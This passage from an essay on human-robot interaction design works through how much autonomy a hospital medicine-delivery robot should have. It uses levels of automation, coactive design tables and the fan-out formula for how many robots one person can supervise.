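If the design passes, the designer considers secondary criteria, such as how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be, then adjusts the levels and repeats the process. Parasuraman and colleagues applied this method to air traffic control. They favoured a high level of automation for gathering and analysing information, provided it was reliable. For decisions, they would allow a high level only where the risk was low. Where the risk was higher, the computer should do no more than suggest an option.

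The FAA, the American aviation regulator, has a stricter design standard. It permits automating a function only if this improves the system's performance without reducing people's involvement, awareness or performance of the task. Taken literally, that would rule out most delivery robots, because a hospital buys one so that porters will be less involved in carrying medicines. The rule makes more sense for functions that people must be ready to take back within seconds.

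A designer also can't rely on a model alone to predict the effect on staff. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with David Kaber, who has developed such models himself, that existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. A hospital should therefore measure the four criteria in a trial with its own nurses and porters.

### Who can help whom?

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) argue that dividing the work between a person and a robot is not enough, because the difficult part is managing how each depends on the other. Some dependencies are hard, meaning the job cannot go ahead without help. Others are soft, such as a warning that would make the work quicker or more reliable but is not essential.

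The designer breaks the job into steps and lists the knowledge, skills and resources that each step needs. For each step, the designer then considers different arrangements, in which the robot does the step with a person's support or the other way round. The designer uses colours to record what each party can contribute.

| Colour | Party doing the step | Party supporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make it more efficient |
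| Yellow | Can do it, but not fully reliably | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Can do part of it | Must supply what is missing |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

Johnson and colleagues illustrate the table with an earlier robot built by Terrence Fong, which could avoid obstacles but could not always tell whether they were solid. Both the robot and the person supporting it were yellow for that judgement. When unsure, the robot sent a picture to a handheld computer and asked whether it could drive through, and if nobody answered in time it decided for itself. For this to work, the person had to see the obstacle (observability), know that the robot would ask before going on (predictability) and be able to change what it did next (directability). The delivery robot needs the same three things if a sheet hanging from a bed blocks its way.

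The team tried the method in the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, a simulated contest held before the 2015 DARPA finals. Operators guided a humanoid through tasks such as connecting a hose, over a link with a delay of at least half a second. The table showed that an operator could do little to help the robot balance with that delay, so the team put a great deal of work into reliable walking. A person could easily recognise the hose, so the team didn't automate that task at all.

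They did try to automate grasping and lifting the hose by recording a successful attempt and playing it back. This failed repeatedly, because the robot could not check its own grip and the operator no longer had a chance to. Playing the script one step at a time let the operator spot a bad grip, but the operator then had to abort and write a new script. The version that worked also let the operator change, repeat or skip a step.

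Over five runs of the hose task, the team used 50 scripts, and half ran without intervention. Eight failed, and the team recovered from all of them. The team won the contest with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up.

The win is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the method contributed, because the 26 teams had different software and operators. The operator also gave one robot full attention. Hose runs were limited to 30 minutes and averaged nine pauses to check a script and seven corrections. Someone at a hospital desk with other work to do could not supervise a robot that closely.

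### How many robots can one person supervise?

In "Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions" (2003), Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple estimate called fan-out. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person then spends helping it.

robots per person = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

For a robot that needs 30 seconds of help after every 10 minutes alone, the ratio is (600 + 30) / 30 = 21. For one that needs 20 seconds of help after every minute alone, it is (60 + 20) / 20 = 4.

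A designer can raise the number of robots one person can supervise in two ways. If the first robot could work alone for 20 minutes instead of 10, one person could supervise 41. One person could also supervise 41 if the robot still stopped every 10 minutes but a better display cut the help it needs from 30 seconds to 15. A better display may be much easier to build and test than a robot that gets stuck half as often, although the person would have to switch between robots twice as often.

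In practice, one person can handle fewer robots than the formula predicts, mainly because it assumes that each robot stops just as the person finishes with the previous one. If robots stop at random, some have to queue. In a standard queueing model, where the time a robot runs unaided and the time it takes to help it both follow exponential distributions, each of the 21 robots waits an average of about 95 seconds for its 30 seconds of help. With ten robots, the average wait is about 19 seconds. The worst case is a shared fault. If a broken lift stops all 21 robots at once, the last one waits ten minutes.

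The person also needs time to work out what has happened. If that takes 30 seconds on top of the 30 seconds of help, the formula gives 11 robots instead of 21. In "Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs", Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2008) added such delays to a simulation of one person supervising several uncrewed aircraft. The predicted number of aircraft the person could supervise fell by up to 67 per cent, mostly because of the time lost when the operator had not noticed a problem. A reduction of that size would bring 21 robots down to 7.

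The answer is very different when someone has to walk to the robot to help it. Freeing a robot by hand may take ten minutes, as long as handling 20 short requests at the desk. The hospital should calculate the two kinds of help separately, especially if porters do one and desk staff the other.

### Five decisions for the delivery robot

A designer can combine these methods into one procedure. The designer describes the job, the building and the people in it, then breaks the job into steps and lists the capabilities that might help with each. For every capability, the designer asks whether it is needed for the primary task, people's safety or a smooth transfer of control. If it isn't needed for any of these, the designer leaves it out. Otherwise, the designer gives the robot the least authority that meets the need and sets a test that it must pass before it goes to work.

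For a hospital with several floors, powered doors on its main corridors and a pharmacist on duty, the record might look like this. The figures are illustrative.

| Capability | What needs it | Verdict | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path planning | Task | Choose freely among approved corridors | No entry to a closed area in 3,000 simulated trips, some with a faulty map, or in trials at each real boundary |
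| Lifts | Task, safety | Ride alone, and if the link fails, get out on an approved floor and park | 59 staged link failures without blocking a lift |
| Speaking to patients | Safety, handover | A few fixed messages and no conversation | Patients, visitors and staff respond correctly to each message |
| Opening doors | Task | Signal powered doors, with no arm | Clear of every fire door in repeated alarm drills |
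| Choosing its next job | None | Follow a queue that the pharmacist can reorder | No urgent medicine arrives later than it did under the pharmacist's own ordering, in a replay of last month's orders |

Autonomy in path planning is the easiest to justify, since a robot that had to ask about every parked bed would save little work. A simple program, separate from the planner, should keep the robot in the approved corridors. If the robot completed 3,000 simulated trips without leaving those corridors, that would support an estimate that it leaves them on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 trips, but only under the simulated conditions. The hospital therefore also needs trials at the real boundaries.

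A hospital delivery robot that loses its link to its operators while in a lift can either stay there or leave unsupervised. Scerri and colleagues list the usual reasons for handing a decision to a person: the person is likely to decide better, the machine is too uncertain, a mistake could do serious harm, or the machine cannot decide at all. All of these depend on someone being available to answer, and nobody is when the link is down. A robot that waits in the lift may delay a patient on the way to surgery. Safety therefore justifies letting the robot leave the lift by itself but not continue the delivery, so it parks with its drawers locked and displays a telephone number.

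Link failures are rare in ordinary work, so the hospital has to stage them. If the robot passes 59 in a row, its failure rate is probably below 5 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). That may be acceptable if the link fails twice a year, but not if it fails daily. A larger fleet also needs a rule about queueing. Goodrich and colleagues cite research on robots that collect pucks and carry them home, in which extra robots could hold up the whole group by crowding around the same spot. Delivery robots could crowd outside a lift, so the hospital might let only one wait there at a time.

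Asking what a capability is for may show that the robot needs less of it. For example, a hospital robot may not need to speak to patients to do its task, but it needs a warning such as "please stand clear" for safety and a message such as "I have stopped, please call the desk" for a handover. Recorded messages cover both, with lights or text for people who cannot hear them. A conversational model could do more, but there is a risk that it would answer a question about someone's medication. If the hospital worries about patients who ask the robot for help, a call button that connects them to a nurse would be safer than a conversational model and much easier to test.

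Doors are a hard dependency because the robot has no arm. It is rated red for opening them, so something else has to do it. Equipping the doors is cheaper than equipping the robot, but it creates a new dependency, because a failure of the door system now stops every delivery. Johnson and colleagues describe the same effect with a guide dog, which handles navigation but whose owner then needs a way to tell it where to go. The robot must also never hold a fire door open, so its behavior in an alarm drill matters more than the number of doors it can pass.

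Choosing the next job is the only capability that nothing on the list requires. The robot can carry every medicine without it, because the pharmacist already knows which ones are urgent. A fixed rule, urgent first and then oldest, does most of what an intelligent scheduler would do, and staff can predict it. Charging is an exception. The hospital can let the robot go to charge on its own between deliveries, since it cannot deliver anything with a flat battery.

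A different situation would change some of these decisions. A robot in a single-floor clinic doesn't need lift software. If a hospital's pharmacy is unstaffed at night, nobody there can reorder the queue, so the hospital may need a more elaborate rule or a nurse with permission to reorder it.

### Where the methods disagree

The methods differ most over detours. Under Beer and colleagues' guidelines, a robot that plans reliably in a familiar building can choose its own detours, because a poor route does little harm. A designer who follows Parasuraman and colleagues would first ask whether staff still know where the robots are, and might have the robot suggest each detour and wait for approval. But approvals take attention: if a robot that already needs 30 seconds of help every 10 minutes also needs two approvals in that time, at 10 seconds each, the number of robots one person can supervise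 falls from 21 to 13. A compromise, based on coactive design, is to let the desk see and change the planned detour without making the robot wait.

For most hospitals, approving the corridors in advance seems better than any of these. It works less well in a building where the closed areas change every day, because someone has to keep the list up to date.

The methods also differ over whether to keep a second way of doing something. In the virtual contest, operators gave 99 per cent of arm commands by dragging a virtual copy of the robot's arms. For the other 1 per cent they set individual joints, and without that option they would have failed three of the five hose runs. A strict defender of minimal autonomy might have removed such a rarely used control. But the control let operators do more and gave the robot no new decisions, so the two views differ less than they seem to. Remote steering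 has the same role in the hospital, and is worth keeping even if staff rarely use it.

### How a wrong choice shows up

Too little autonomy is usually easy to notice. The robot keeps asking for help, requests go unanswered, and nurses start to collect urgent medicines themselves. The hospital can spot the problem earlier by recording actual neglect and interaction times and using them in the fan-out formula. If it planned for robots to work alone for 10 minutes and finds that they stop every 4, one person can supervise at most 9 robots, and fewer once queues are taken into account. More autonomy may not be the remedy, since if most stops happen at one door, the hospital should fix that door instead.

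Too much autonomy can go unnoticed for longer, because deliveries look normal until something goes wrong. Staff may not know where a robot is or why it took a particular route. They may press the stop button more often, or switch the robot off during busy hours. Some warning signs appear only in a drill. For example, a desk worker who has not steered the robot for months may no longer be able to get it out of a lift.

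Approval records are easy to misread. If hospital staff have accepted 498 of 500 proposed detours, the robot may be good enough to go ahead without asking, or staff may have stopped checking them. The hospital can find out by inserting 20 obviously bad proposals in a training exercise. If staff reject nearly all of them, they are checking the proposals, and the robot's record is a reason to give it more authority. If they accept most of them, the approval step offers no protection. Removing it would save time without making deliveries less safe, but the hospital would then need another safeguard against bad routes.

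Any correction changes the design, so the designer has to check the affected steps again. Suppose porters complain that the robot stops too readily for people, and the supplier makes it stop less readily. It will finish more deliveries and ask for help less often, but porters who had learned that it always stops may step in front of it, expecting it to stop.
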